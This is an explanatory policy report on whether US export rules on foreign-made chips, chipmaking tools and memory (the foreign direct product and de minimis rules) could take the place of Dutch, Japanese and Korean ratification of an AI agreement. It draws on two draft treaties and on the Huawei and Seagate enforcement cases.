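# US extraterritorial export rules as a substitute for allied ratification of an AI agreement

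## What an AI agreement would ask of chipmaking countries

An AI agreement would be a treaty or similar accord under which states limit or monitor the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Several detailed proposals work through hardware, because developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, and firms in a handful of countries make those chips, their memory and the equipment used to manufacture them. Apart from the United States, the main producing countries are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States already applies its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian and dual-use goods, to many products made in those places, largely through provisions called the foreign direct product rules. This raises the question of what a country's ratification of an AI agreement would add if the United States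 can already stop that country's firms from shipping a product.

No AI agreement is in force as of late 2026, so any account of what one would ask of chipmaking countries is a projection from drafts that researchers have written. In September President Trump and President Xi agreed to a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence", with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The official wording, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces from both capitals, commits them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should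 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. Sharing test methods would fall far short of limiting chips or training, and because the dialogue is bilateral, it does not include the Dutch, Japanese and Korean governments.

### From design file to data centre

Engineers design AI chips with specialised software sold mainly by American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia, also American, designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose researchers believe that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. Nvidia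 sends its designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for other companies. That foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced AI processors at around 90 percent in 2025, and thought that only two or three plants could run the process used to make most of them.

Inside a chip plant, a lithography machine uses light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. Other machines deposit material, etch it away and measure the result, and the cycle repeats for each layer. The finest layers on leading chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines. Plants can print coarser layers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which ASML, Nikon and Canon all make. Nikon and Canon are Japanese, and Japanese firms also supply many of the wafers and much of the other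 equipment.

The processor then needs memory fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market, according to a post by MIRI's governance team on how an agreement could work with incomplete membership. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. After testing, companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the units into servers, which go to data centres in many countries, including the producing countries.

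The AI chip supply chain is unusually concentrated. Many of its steps have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Belfield and co-authors also estimate that roughly one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so controls could in principle leave phones and cars alone. China is an important exception to this concentration because it is building each step of the chain for itself. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think its progress is slow, but acknowledge that Chinese firms already produce some notable AI chips. Controls on Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese firms slow a Chinese plant by keeping tools from it, but they don't reveal what the plant makes.

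### How a country becomes bound

A state becomes bound by a treaty in several steps, which can take years. Negotiators agree on a text, and governments sign it. If the treaty is subject to ratification, as arms control treaties normally are, signing does not yet bind a state to carry out the terms. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. It usually follows domestic approval, which comes from the States General in the Netherlands, the Diet in Japan, the National Assembly in South Korea for treaties of this weight, and two-thirds of the senators voting in the United States. A state that has not consented is a non-party and has no obligations under the treaty.

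Ratification also tends to produce domestic law. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which led Congress to pass an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department to write regulations for American companies. Dutch or Korean ratification would presumably lead to a similar statute giving national officials power over ASML or SK Hynix at home.

Entry into force is a separate event, the date on which the treaty starts to operate for the states that have ratified it. The text normally sets the conditions for this. If it does not, the Vienna Convention's default rule requires every negotiating state to consent first. These conditions can greatly affect how soon a treaty takes effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, required ratification by three named states and any 40 others. It entered into force in 1970, less than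 two years after it opened for signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by all of 44 named states with nuclear reactors. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because several of the 44, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

An AI agreement would face the same choice about which states must ratify before it takes effect, though with a shorter list. If the text named the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, on the reasonable ground that the agreement cannot work without them, each would hold a veto over the start date. A coalition crisis in The Hague or an election in Seoul could delay duties that Washington and Beijing had already accepted, and a government that wanted concessions on another issue would have an incentive to wait. Taiwan is a harder case because it cannot join most treaties. If the text named only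 the United States and China, the agreement could start sooner, but ASML and SK Hynix would be based in countries outside it until their governments chose to join. States can reduce the problem by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally while their parliaments deliberate, though a government may lack the domestic authority to do so for duties this intrusive.

Some deadlines in Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement start when it enters into force, including the 120 days parties would have to find their larger groups of AI chips and move them into declared facilities. Yet the articles on governance, amendment and duration don't specify which states must ratify the agreement for it to take effect. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow once the United States and China lead. That political forecast may be right, but if ratification is delayed, chips that leave the factory in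 the meantime will, by their own account, be harder to find later. US export rules are attractive because Washington can apply them without waiting for an allied parliament.

### Two drafts and six duties

The MIRI draft and Belfield's proposal call for different coalitions. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues seek to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement as the initial members of an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT, whose parties may not export nuclear material to states outside international safeguards. Parties to the chips agreement would withhold large quantities of advanced AI chips from any state that a new International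 AI Agency had not found compliant. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part, and Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is the more likely outcome.

Between them, the two texts yield six duties for a producing country.

| Duty | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Deny chips and tools to non-parties | Yes (Article VI) | Yes, for states outside the safeguards |
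| Report production | Indirectly, through outside monitoring of plants (Article VI) | Indirectly, through company reports of transfers |
| Track chips | Yes (Articles V and VI) | Yes |
| Admit inspectors | Yes (Articles V, VII and X) | Yes, as random audits |
| Limit domestic AI training | Yes, with numerical ceilings (Article IV) | Yes, for "excessively risky" runs |
| Cap output if required | Yes, at the council's choice (Article VI) | No |

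Denial is the duty closest to what export controls already do. The others mostly concern what happens inside the producing country, in its chip plants and data centres. The MIRI draft's version of denial goes further than a ban on sales to outsiders. Exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties would face a presumption of refusal, and less specialised chips, down to the 28-nanometre generation that many ordinary products use, would need authorisation. Chips could move fairly freely between parties, but each transfer of equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council. Read literally, this rule would prevent ASML from sending a lithography machine to a Samsung plant in South Korea unless Washington and Beijing agreed, even if the Netherlands and South Korea were both parties. Scher and colleagues justify the rule by noting that AI chips are useful for a few years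 while a machine can produce them for many, and that a state might join the agreement, build up an industry and then leave. Belfield would confine denial to the most advanced AI chips and the very advanced equipment needed to make them, and would readmit a buyer whose government came into compliance.

Production reporting has the least support in the texts. Neither proposal requires governments to report periodically how many AI chips their factories made. Scher and colleagues rely on monitors at the plants, starting with the fabrication of processors and HBM, and would halt production wherever monitoring proved unworkable. Belfield would have chip producers, sellers and resellers report their transfers to a registry, which he thinks could begin with six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The duty still follows from both designs, because an authority cannot tell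 whether its register is complete without knowing how many chips left each factory.

The MIRI draft and Belfield's proposal would both track chips after production. Under the MIRI draft, each party would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would be updated at least every 90 days. Owners could not move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Belfield would give each chip a unique identity and keep a chain of custody, making the last recorded holder responsible if a chip went missing. Someone would have to check these records against the hardware, so both schemes would require countries to admit inspectors to chip plants as well as data centres.

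The fifth duty concerns the training of AI models rather than trade. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps by which researchers measure the size of a run. That ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a Korean company training a mid-sized model in Seoul would have to satisfy both. Belfield's agreement sets no ceiling. He would leave the details to national regulators working to common safeguards, and he notes that 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the limit Scher and colleagues propose, had emerged by 2024 as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. For a country whose companies both make AI hardware and train models, the choice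 between these figures could matter more than any export provision.

Only the MIRI draft includes a cap on output, and it makes the cap optional. The Executive Council could limit the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace ageing ones and allow modest growth. The cap is meant to prevent a state from building a stockpile that would let it race ahead after quitting the agreement. Belfield has reason to omit a cap, since access to new chips is the main reward he offers for joining. For Taiwan and South Korea, a cap could be the most expensive of the six duties, because it would restrict sales to approved customers as well as suspect ones.

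A producing country's parliament would surely ask who would set such a cap. With the initial council of two, the Netherlands and South Korea would accept limits on their leading industries without a vote on them, although the council could admit more members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant of the same text published online, has a conference in which every party votes and a 15-seat council with ten elected members. Scher and colleagues would let a party withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Most countries would have to empty some data centres, but Taiwan or South Korea would have to close much of its chip industry, which gives its government good reason to hesitate before ratifying.

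## How US export rules apply to goods made abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over exports of items under US jurisdiction, including sales by foreign companies and shipments between two foreign countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that power to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The Act also allows the government to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US security, and to restrict exports to further US foreign policy or fulfil declared international obligations. The Bureau of Industry and Security has justified its chip controls chiefly by reference to China. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) argues that advanced chips could help China modernise its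 armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out mass surveillance. Those arguments would be of little use for an AI agreement that included China. A rule that carried out a ratified agreement could presumably rest on US international obligations, but a rule issued before ratification would have to rest on foreign policy or national security.

### Scope comes before licensing

An item that is "subject to the EAR" is under BIS's jurisdiction, but it does not necessarily need a licence. For example, an office chair in a Chicago warehouse is subject to the EAR, but its owner can normally ship it to Canada without a licence.

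Part 734 of the regulations, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, defines the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS has jurisdiction over everything inside the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, and two groups of foreign-made goods. The de minimis rule covers goods that contain enough controlled US content, and the foreign direct product rules (FDPRs) cover goods that companies make with certain US technology or software, or with equipment derived from it.

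If an item is within that scope, the exporter has to find out whether the transaction needs a licence, which depends on the item's entry on the Commerce Control List, its destination, the recipient and the use. Some transactions that would need a licence qualify for a licence exception. For the others, BIS applies a review policy, which can be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case decision or a presumption of denial, the only one of the three that is close to a ban.

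The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to keep the foreign direct product rules (FDPRs) among the prohibitions in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and in a footnote to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that may receive specified goods only under licence. According to the Federal Register (2022) notice, BIS moved them into part 734 to make clear that they determine which items are subject to the EAR. Extending an FDPR to a Dutch or Korean product therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has to stop shipping it. A company exporting such a product from the Netherlands must comply with Dutch law as well as the EAR, and approval from one government does not bind the other.

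### Counting the American parts

The de minimis rule is a matter of arithmetic:

US share (%) = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100

For most destinations, including China, the rule does not cover a product if its US share is 25 percent or less. The limit is 10 percent for a few countries under US embargoes or terrorism designations, such as Iran and North Korea.

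According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, US-origin items count as "controlled" only if they would need a licence or a licence exception to go to the product's final destination. The exporter values the controlled US content at its fair market price where the factory is, and the whole product at its fair market price where the buyer is. The calculation excludes American technology used to design the product.

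Suppose a European company sells a machine for 60 million euros, and the machine contains 9 million euros of US parts that would need a licence for China. The US share is 15 percent, so the EAR would not cover the machine under the de minimis rule if it goes to China, where the threshold is 25 percent, but would if it goes to Iran, where the threshold is lower. If the machine also contains 8 million euros of American motors and cables that need no licence for China, the share for China is still 15 percent. If BIS later required a licence for the motors and cables, the share would rise to 28 percent and the machine would come under the EAR without any change to its design. The manufacturer could bring the share back down to 25 percent, the most the rule allows, by replacing 2 million euros of American parts with parts made elsewhere.

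Outsiders can't easily calculate the share of controlled US content in a real product, because manufacturers do the calculation themselves and keep it in their own records. BIS requires them to file a report only when the product is technology. ASML told investors in October 2022 that its systems contained limited US technology, although it makes light sources for them in San Diego. The share in Japanese equipment probably varies considerably between machines. Korean HBM is likely to have a very low share because a memory stack contains few bought-in parts. Its main US connection is the equipment used to make it, which the de minimis rule does not count.

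BIS has set the threshold at zero for some chipmaking equipment. Under one provision, any controlled US content brings certain DUV lithography machines under US rules if they will be used to make advanced logic chips. This provision does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, so the provision currently has no effect on either country's exports of these machines. It would presumably apply again if either country removed them from its list.

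In December 2024 BIS added zero thresholds for other equipment that contains a US-origin chip listed in the relevant categories of the control list. One such chip on a control board can bring the equipment under US export rules, whatever the chip's price. The thresholds apply mainly to equipment going to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and BIS exempts many allied exporters.

### Following the technology

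Whether the FDPRs apply to a product depends on how it was made, not on the value of its parts. BIS defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or piece of software. Each rule has a product scope, which covers the kind of item and its required link to US technology, and a destination scope, which covers the relevant countries, buyers or uses. A rule brings an item under the EAR only if the item meets both.

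A foreign-made item can fall within a rule's product scope because of the technology or software used to make it. A processor that a Taiwanese foundry makes from Nvidia's controlled American technology is a direct product of that technology. A tool that a Japanese company built from listed American engineering data would likewise be a direct product of that data. This is true even though the factory, its owner and all its workers are outside the United States.

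A foreign-made item can also fall within product scope because of the plant that made it. This happens if the plant, or any "major component" of it, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to making the item, including test equipment. Chips from a plant with hundreds of Japanese and Dutch machines could therefore meet the test because of a single American etching tool. Most provisions also count equipment built outside the United States if it derives from the specified US technology.

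Since the December 2024 rule, a chipmaking machine meets the product scope if it merely contains something made with equipment that US technology produced. For example, a hypothetical Japanese deposition machine has no American parts and no American technology in its design, but its controller includes a cheap chip that a Taiwanese foundry made with an American etching tool. The machine's US share under the de minimis formula is zero, but it can still be subject to the EAR because US technology produced the tool that helped make the chip.

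An exporter could hardly trace the history of every chip in a large machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore presumes, based on what it calls supply chain data, that every integrated circuit was produced using at least one qualifying US tool. If a machine of a listed type contains a chip, the exporter must treat that as a "red flag" and resolve it before shipping. The rule does not include the data, but the presumption is plausible given how common American tools are in chip plants. Since almost every modern machine contains a chip, the practical limits on these rules are the equipment list, the destination and the exemptions.

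Destination scope varies by rule and can cover a group of countries, buyers with a particular mark on the Entity List, or a use such as a supercomputer in China. BIS can change it by regulation, and has done so quickly. In October 2022 it aimed a new rule for AI chips at China. In October 2023 it widened the licence requirement to several groups of countries, and the text now has a worldwide scope. To support an AI agreement, BIS could in principle write a destination scope covering the non-parties. No such provision exists, and the current country groups would fit badly because they treat China as the main country to exclude.

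Most of the provisions that matter for AI chips and chipmaking equipment also depend on the exporter's "knowledge" of where the item is going or who will use it. Knowledge includes having reason to know, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS publishes examples of red flags, such as an order for advanced equipment from a plant that supposedly makes only older chips, a new customer that shares senior engineers with a company on the Entity List, or a customer whose building is physically connected to one where advanced production takes place.

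Instead of relying on the exporter's judgement, BIS can notify a company that a particular foreign-made item is subject to the EAR and needs a licence. It can give this notice orally, with written notice to follow within two working days. A treaty body could not easily act that quickly. But BIS must first learn of the transaction, and the exporter may not know about a buyer hidden behind two resellers.

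### The rules now in the regulation

The foreign direct product rules (FDPRs) are in section 734.9 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The table below summarises them as they stood in August 2026. Country Group D:1 contains countries of national security concern, and D:5 contains those under US arms embargoes. China is in both. E:1 and E:2 cover countries subject to terrorism-related controls or broad embargoes.

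| Provision | Foreign-made goods | Destination, buyer or use |
|---|---|---|
| National security (b) | Goods on the control list for national security reasons | Countries in D:1, E:1 or E:2 |
| Satellite and military items (c, d) | Items in the matching US control categories | D:5, E:1 and E:2, with more countries for military items |
| Entity List footnote 1 (e)(1) | Any item made with specified electronics, computing or telecommunications technology | Buyers with this footnote, including Huawei |
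| Entity List footnote 4 (e)(2) | Any item made with a slightly wider set of technology | Buyers with this footnote |
| Entity List footnote 5 and advanced plants (e)(3) | Many types of chipmaking equipment | Buyers with this footnote, and plants in Macau or D:5 that make advanced logic or memory chips |
| Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea (f, g) | A very wide range of goods | These destinations, and listed military or procurement buyers |
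| Advanced computing (h) | AI chips, HBM and computers containing AI chips | Any destination worldwide; also chip production technology from companies based in Macau or D:5 |
| Supercomputers (i) | Any item made with specified technology | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Iran (j) | A wide range of listed goods | Iran and its government |
| Chipmaking equipment (k) | Specified advanced tools, including the most precise lithography machines | Macau and D:5 |
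| AI model weights (l) | Certain models trained abroad on controlled chips | Any destination worldwide |

Older summaries of these rules can be misleading. *Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) table dated 17 December 2024, limits the footnote 5 rule to buyers on the Entity List, but the current text also covers unlisted companies at advanced chip plants. The table also applies the advanced computing rule to fewer destinations and has no provision for model weights. The current text applies both provisions worldwide, using wording from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but the wording was still in the regulation in August 2026. The text alone therefore makes the rules look broader than they are in practice.

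A September 2025 amendment extended the Entity List provisions to foreign companies in which listed firms hold a combined stake of 50 percent or more. In November 2025, BIS suspended this extension until 9 November 2026.

Footnotes 1 and 4 concern particular buyers and can apply to any product made with the specified technology. Footnote 1's licence requirement dates from August 2020, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. Footnote 5 concerns a plant's supply of tools and does not cover chips or most other goods the plant might buy. The advanced computing and chipmaking equipment provisions are defined by product, so they do not need a list of suspect companies. They would be easier than the footnotes to adapt for denying chips to whole countries.

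### Three exports

#### A Dutch lithography machine

In a hypothetical sale, ASML sells one of its most precise DUV machines to a plant in China that makes advanced logic chips. Controlled US parts account for 15 percent of the machine's value, below the normal 25 percent threshold. But the machine contains chips, so BIS presumes that it meets the product scope of the chipmaking equipment rule. China is within the rule's destination scope, and ASML knows the machine is going there. On that presumption, the machine is subject to the EAR.

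The rule nevertheless does not require a US licence in this case. BIS exempts exports from a list of countries that includes the Netherlands, unless the exporter has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The exemption applies only to equipment that is subject to the EAR through this FDPR or the related zero threshold, so if controlled US parts made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value, ASML would apparently still need a licence under the ordinary rules.

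ASML would also have to check the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. These require a licence for specified items when the exporter knows they are going to certain uses or users, unless an exclusion applies. If they did not require a licence for this export, the Dutch government would decide whether to allow it under its own export control law. BIS could end the exemption by changing its regulation.

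#### An AI chip from Taiwan

The advanced computing rule would apply if a Taiwanese foundry used American equipment to make a data-centre AI chip for a company in Singapore whose parent is based in China. It would also apply if the chip were a direct product of American technology or software. The rule's current text covers any destination. The December 2024 version would also have covered this sale, because it applied to companies with Chinese parents wherever those companies were.

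The chip needs a US licence even though it will never enter China, because BIS's end-use rule covers AI chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The exemption for Dutch machines does not extend to chips. The US government would decide whether the sale went ahead, subject to any separate decision by Taiwan.

The rules are stricter if the Chinese group designed the chip itself. The advanced computing rule can apply to the design data the group sends to the foundry. BIS also presumes that an advanced logic chip exported by a foundry or packaging company is a data-centre AI chip, so the foundry must show otherwise. This presumption helps against customers who misdescribe a chip, but less against customers who conceal their owners.

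#### Korean memory for China

SK Hynix sells stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) directly to a Chinese company that will join them to its own AI processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls HBM by memory bandwidth density, which is the amount of data a stack can move each second divided by its area. The threshold is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A hypothetical stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and covers 100 square millimetres has a density of 8, four times the threshold. BIS noted in December 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

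Because the Korean plant uses American tools, its HBM falls under the advanced computing rule. SK Hynix needs a licence to send the HBM to China, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. If the buyer in China belonged to a company from the United States or another country outside Country Group D:5, BIS would apply a presumption of approval.

A licence exception also covers HBM with a density below 3.3, though the stack in this example is far above that. Under this exception, a Korean supplier may send eligible HBM to a packaging plant in China, but the finished chips must come back to the supplier unless the plant belongs to a company from the United States or certain partner countries. The supplier then counts the HBM units in the returned chips. If the count differs by more than 1 percent from the number sent, the supplier must resolve the discrepancy or report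 it to BIS within 60 days. An AI agreement would need a similar check for chips generally, on a far larger scale.

BIS applies the HBM licence requirement only to memory that companies ship separately. Once a packaging plant has joined the memory to a processor, the finished chip's classification determines whether it needs a licence. This avoids controlling the same component twice, but it also means that HBM can avoid the licence requirement if it is packaged in a chip that falls outside the definition of a controlled AI chip.

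### American parts, software and staff

Besides the FDPRs, the United States can control foreign producers through the US-origin parts they use. These parts remain subject to the EAR after they leave the United States, and the de minimis thresholds don't apply to parts shipped separately. A machine shipped from the Netherlands to China without a US licence may later need an American replacement part. Whoever sends that part to China must check whether it needs a licence, and a plant that cannot get spares may have to run its machines less or shut some down. US rules also cover parts sent to the manufacturer. When ASML's San Diego factory sends a light source to the Netherlands, the shipment is a US export. BIS could in principle require a licence for such shipments to support an AI agreement, although this would be a severe step against an ally.

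Software gives the United States a more regular point of control, because many customers must renew their right to use it. BIS gives a licence key the same classification as the software or hardware it unlocks. If BIS adds a customer to the Entity List after the customer has bought American chip-design software, a later renewal key may need an export licence even though the original sale did not. The customer could keep old files and perhaps an old version of the program, but would struggle to use current tools lawfully.

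Some of the EAR's rules also restrict what "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and American companies, may do abroad. Since October 2022 BIS has required licences for certain support that US persons give to advanced chip production in China, and this can apply even where the equipment itself is outside the EAR. The first version of this requirement caused immediate difficulty for foreign toolmakers with American engineers. BIS later exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States or partner countries, provided that those companies do not have a Chinese majority owner. The exemption therefore covers an American working for ASML but not one working for a Chinese chipmaker, and BIS could narrow it if it wanted more control over servicing.

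A foreign company with no American staff may still have good reason to obey US export rules, because BIS can issue a denial order barring it from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR. If a chipmaker depends on American tools, spare parts and design software, losing access to them could cost it much more than losing one Chinese customer.

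## The case that US rules can replace allied ratification

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bring an export rule into force before publishing its text. Foreign companies that depend on American tools and customers have strong reasons to obey, even if their own governments have accepted no duty to do so. On this view, US rules could replace Dutch, Japanese or Korean ratification of an AI agreement.

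Most of this argument comes from people who defend extraterritorial controls on China and were not writing about a treaty, so applying their reasoning to an AI agreement is an extrapolation. In *Written Testimony*, Allen (2025) defended the controls on AI chips before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, supports using the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) as a fallback if allies do not match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

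Very few people have to agree before BIS acts. Congress has exempted BIS's export rules from the usual requirements of advance notice and public comment. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote. Allied governments have been slower, even when no treaty was involved. The Dutch and Japanese versions of the October 2022 US controls on chipmaking equipment came nine to eleven months later, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

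### How the United States cut off Huawei

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List. The listing required a licence only for items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and many of Huawei's most important chips were not. Its design arm, HiSilicon, relied on outside manufacturers such as TSMC, which used American technology and software. According to *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei*, a note by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, BIS thought this arrangement undermined the listing.

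BIS took a year to act on the gap but moved quickly once it had decided. The rule in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) took effect on 15 May 2020, four days before publication. It covered chip designs that Huawei produced with specified technology or software under US jurisdiction, such as chip-design programs. It also covered chips that a foreign foundry made from Huawei's designs, if the foundry used equipment derived from US technology. Foundries had until 14 September to deliver chips already in production.

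Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright pointed out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap on 17 August with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which applied regardless of who had designed the chip. A supplier needed a licence if it knew that Huawei was a party to the sale or that the chip would go into something Huawei made or ordered. BIS would presume denial, except for items that could support only telecoms below the 5G level, which it would consider case by case. It also listed 38 more affiliates, bringing the total to 153 companies. BIS refused an industry association's request to exempt some older analogue chips, including those made on 28-nanometre processes. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require authorisation for chips down to the same generation, so a US rule could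 reach about as far as their denial article.

BIS allowed more time where its controls would hurt American companies. In May 2019 it issued a temporary licence for some support of existing Huawei networks, which it kept extending until August 2020. An association of rural carriers had told BIS that as many as a quarter of them used Huawei equipment.

TSMC complied at once. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reports that its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July 2020 that the company "did not take any new orders from Huawei since May 15" and had no plan to ship wafers after 14 September. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, with 14 percent of its 2019 sales. This is strong evidence that a foreign company will give up a lot of business to keep access to American technology, even without a vote by its own legislature. But TSMC could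 spare the business, since its revenue rose by 28.9 percent in the second quarter and it was already working with other customers to fill its capacity. A company with no replacement buyers would have more reason to resist, or to ask its government for help.

### What happened to Huawei's chips, phones and revenue

Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put HiSilicon's share of the smartphone chip market at 16 percent in the second quarter of 2020. The share fell to 3 percent a year later, 0.4 percent in the second quarter of 2022 and zero the next quarter, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei has ran out of chips for smartphones*. TechNode (2022), citing the same research, reported that Huawei had used up its stock and could not get newer chips from TSMC or Samsung. The rule therefore took about two years to have its full effect on phone chips. A cut-off under an AI agreement would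 probably have a similar lag, since a non-party that expected the cut-off would buy chips in advance.

Huawei's phone sales fell faster. It shipped 240.6 million phones in 2019, 188.5 million in 2020 and 35 million in 2021, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*. Part of the last drop occurred because Huawei sold its Honor brand to escape the US restrictions, so Honor's phones no longer counted towards the total. Adding back the 39.8 million phones Honor shipped in 2021 gives 74.8 million, still 60 percent below 2020. The 2019 listing had also cut Huawei off from Google's apps, which hurt its sales outside China, so the chip rules can't have caused the whole decline.

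Huawei's total revenue fell 28.5 percent, from 891.4 billion yuan in 2020 to 636.8 billion in 2021, according to Capacity Media's *Huawei revenue falls 28.5% in a year as US sanctions continue*. Most of the decline came from its consumer business, where Fierce Network's *Huawei revenue drops, profits jump in 2021* reported that revenue fell by nearly half to 243.4 billion yuan. Yet Huawei reported a net profit of 113.7 billion yuan, probably helped by the sale of Honor. It spent 142.7 billion yuan on research and development, or 22.4 percent of its revenue, the highest share in ten years. The controls destroyed much of Huawei's phone business but left it with plenty of money to spend on alternatives to American technology.

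### The Seagate penalty

Companies obey partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can punish them. In April 2023 it fined the American disk-drive maker Seagate and its Singapore subsidiary $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7.4 million foreign-made drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without a licence. According to *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), this was the largest standalone administrative penalty the bureau had ever imposed, and more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. Seagate also had to accept several years of audits and a suspended order that could cut it off from American exports.

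Only two other companies could make such drives, and both had publicly stopped selling to Huawei soon after the August 2020 rule. Seagate announced in September 2020 that it would keep selling, and became Huawei's only source. Two of the three suppliers therefore complied without being penalized. Seagate paid a large penalty, but not until nineteen months after its last unlawful shipment.

The case is weaker evidence of how BIS would deal with a determined foreign company. Seagate has its headquarters in California, where US authorities can easily enforce a fine, and it had announced what it was doing. BIS would find it much harder to detect a concealed sale, like the one through which dies made by TSMC later reached Huawei. If the goods were AI chips and the buyer was a non-party, a fine nineteen months later would not recover the chips or undo the training done on them.

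### From one company to Chinese AI computing

In October 2022 BIS used the same method against Chinese AI computing as a whole. The controls were meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese AI developers and to prevent China from making substitutes, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. New FDPR provisions covered foreign-made AI chips and items for Chinese supercomputers. Without these provisions, a Chinese company cut off from Nvidia could have asked a foreign foundry to make an equivalent chip.

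Washington consulted its allies before issuing the October 2022 rules but acted alone. Taiwan then announced that it would support enforcement of the new FDPR provisions, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. This precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid ratification, because a public statement from Taipei was enough without a treaty. But Taiwan's support also meant that TSMC never had to choose between American law and its own government, so the episode doesn't show what a foundry would do if its government told it to ignore BIS.

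Control over chipmaking equipment was less secure. CSIS called the decision to act first "a major diplomatic gamble". It thought China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to join the controls, and CSIS considered their cooperation essential to the policy beyond the short term. BIS now has wider legal reach over foreign machines, but it exempts Dutch and Japanese exports from much of that reach and has not shown that it could enforce the rules if the two governments objected.

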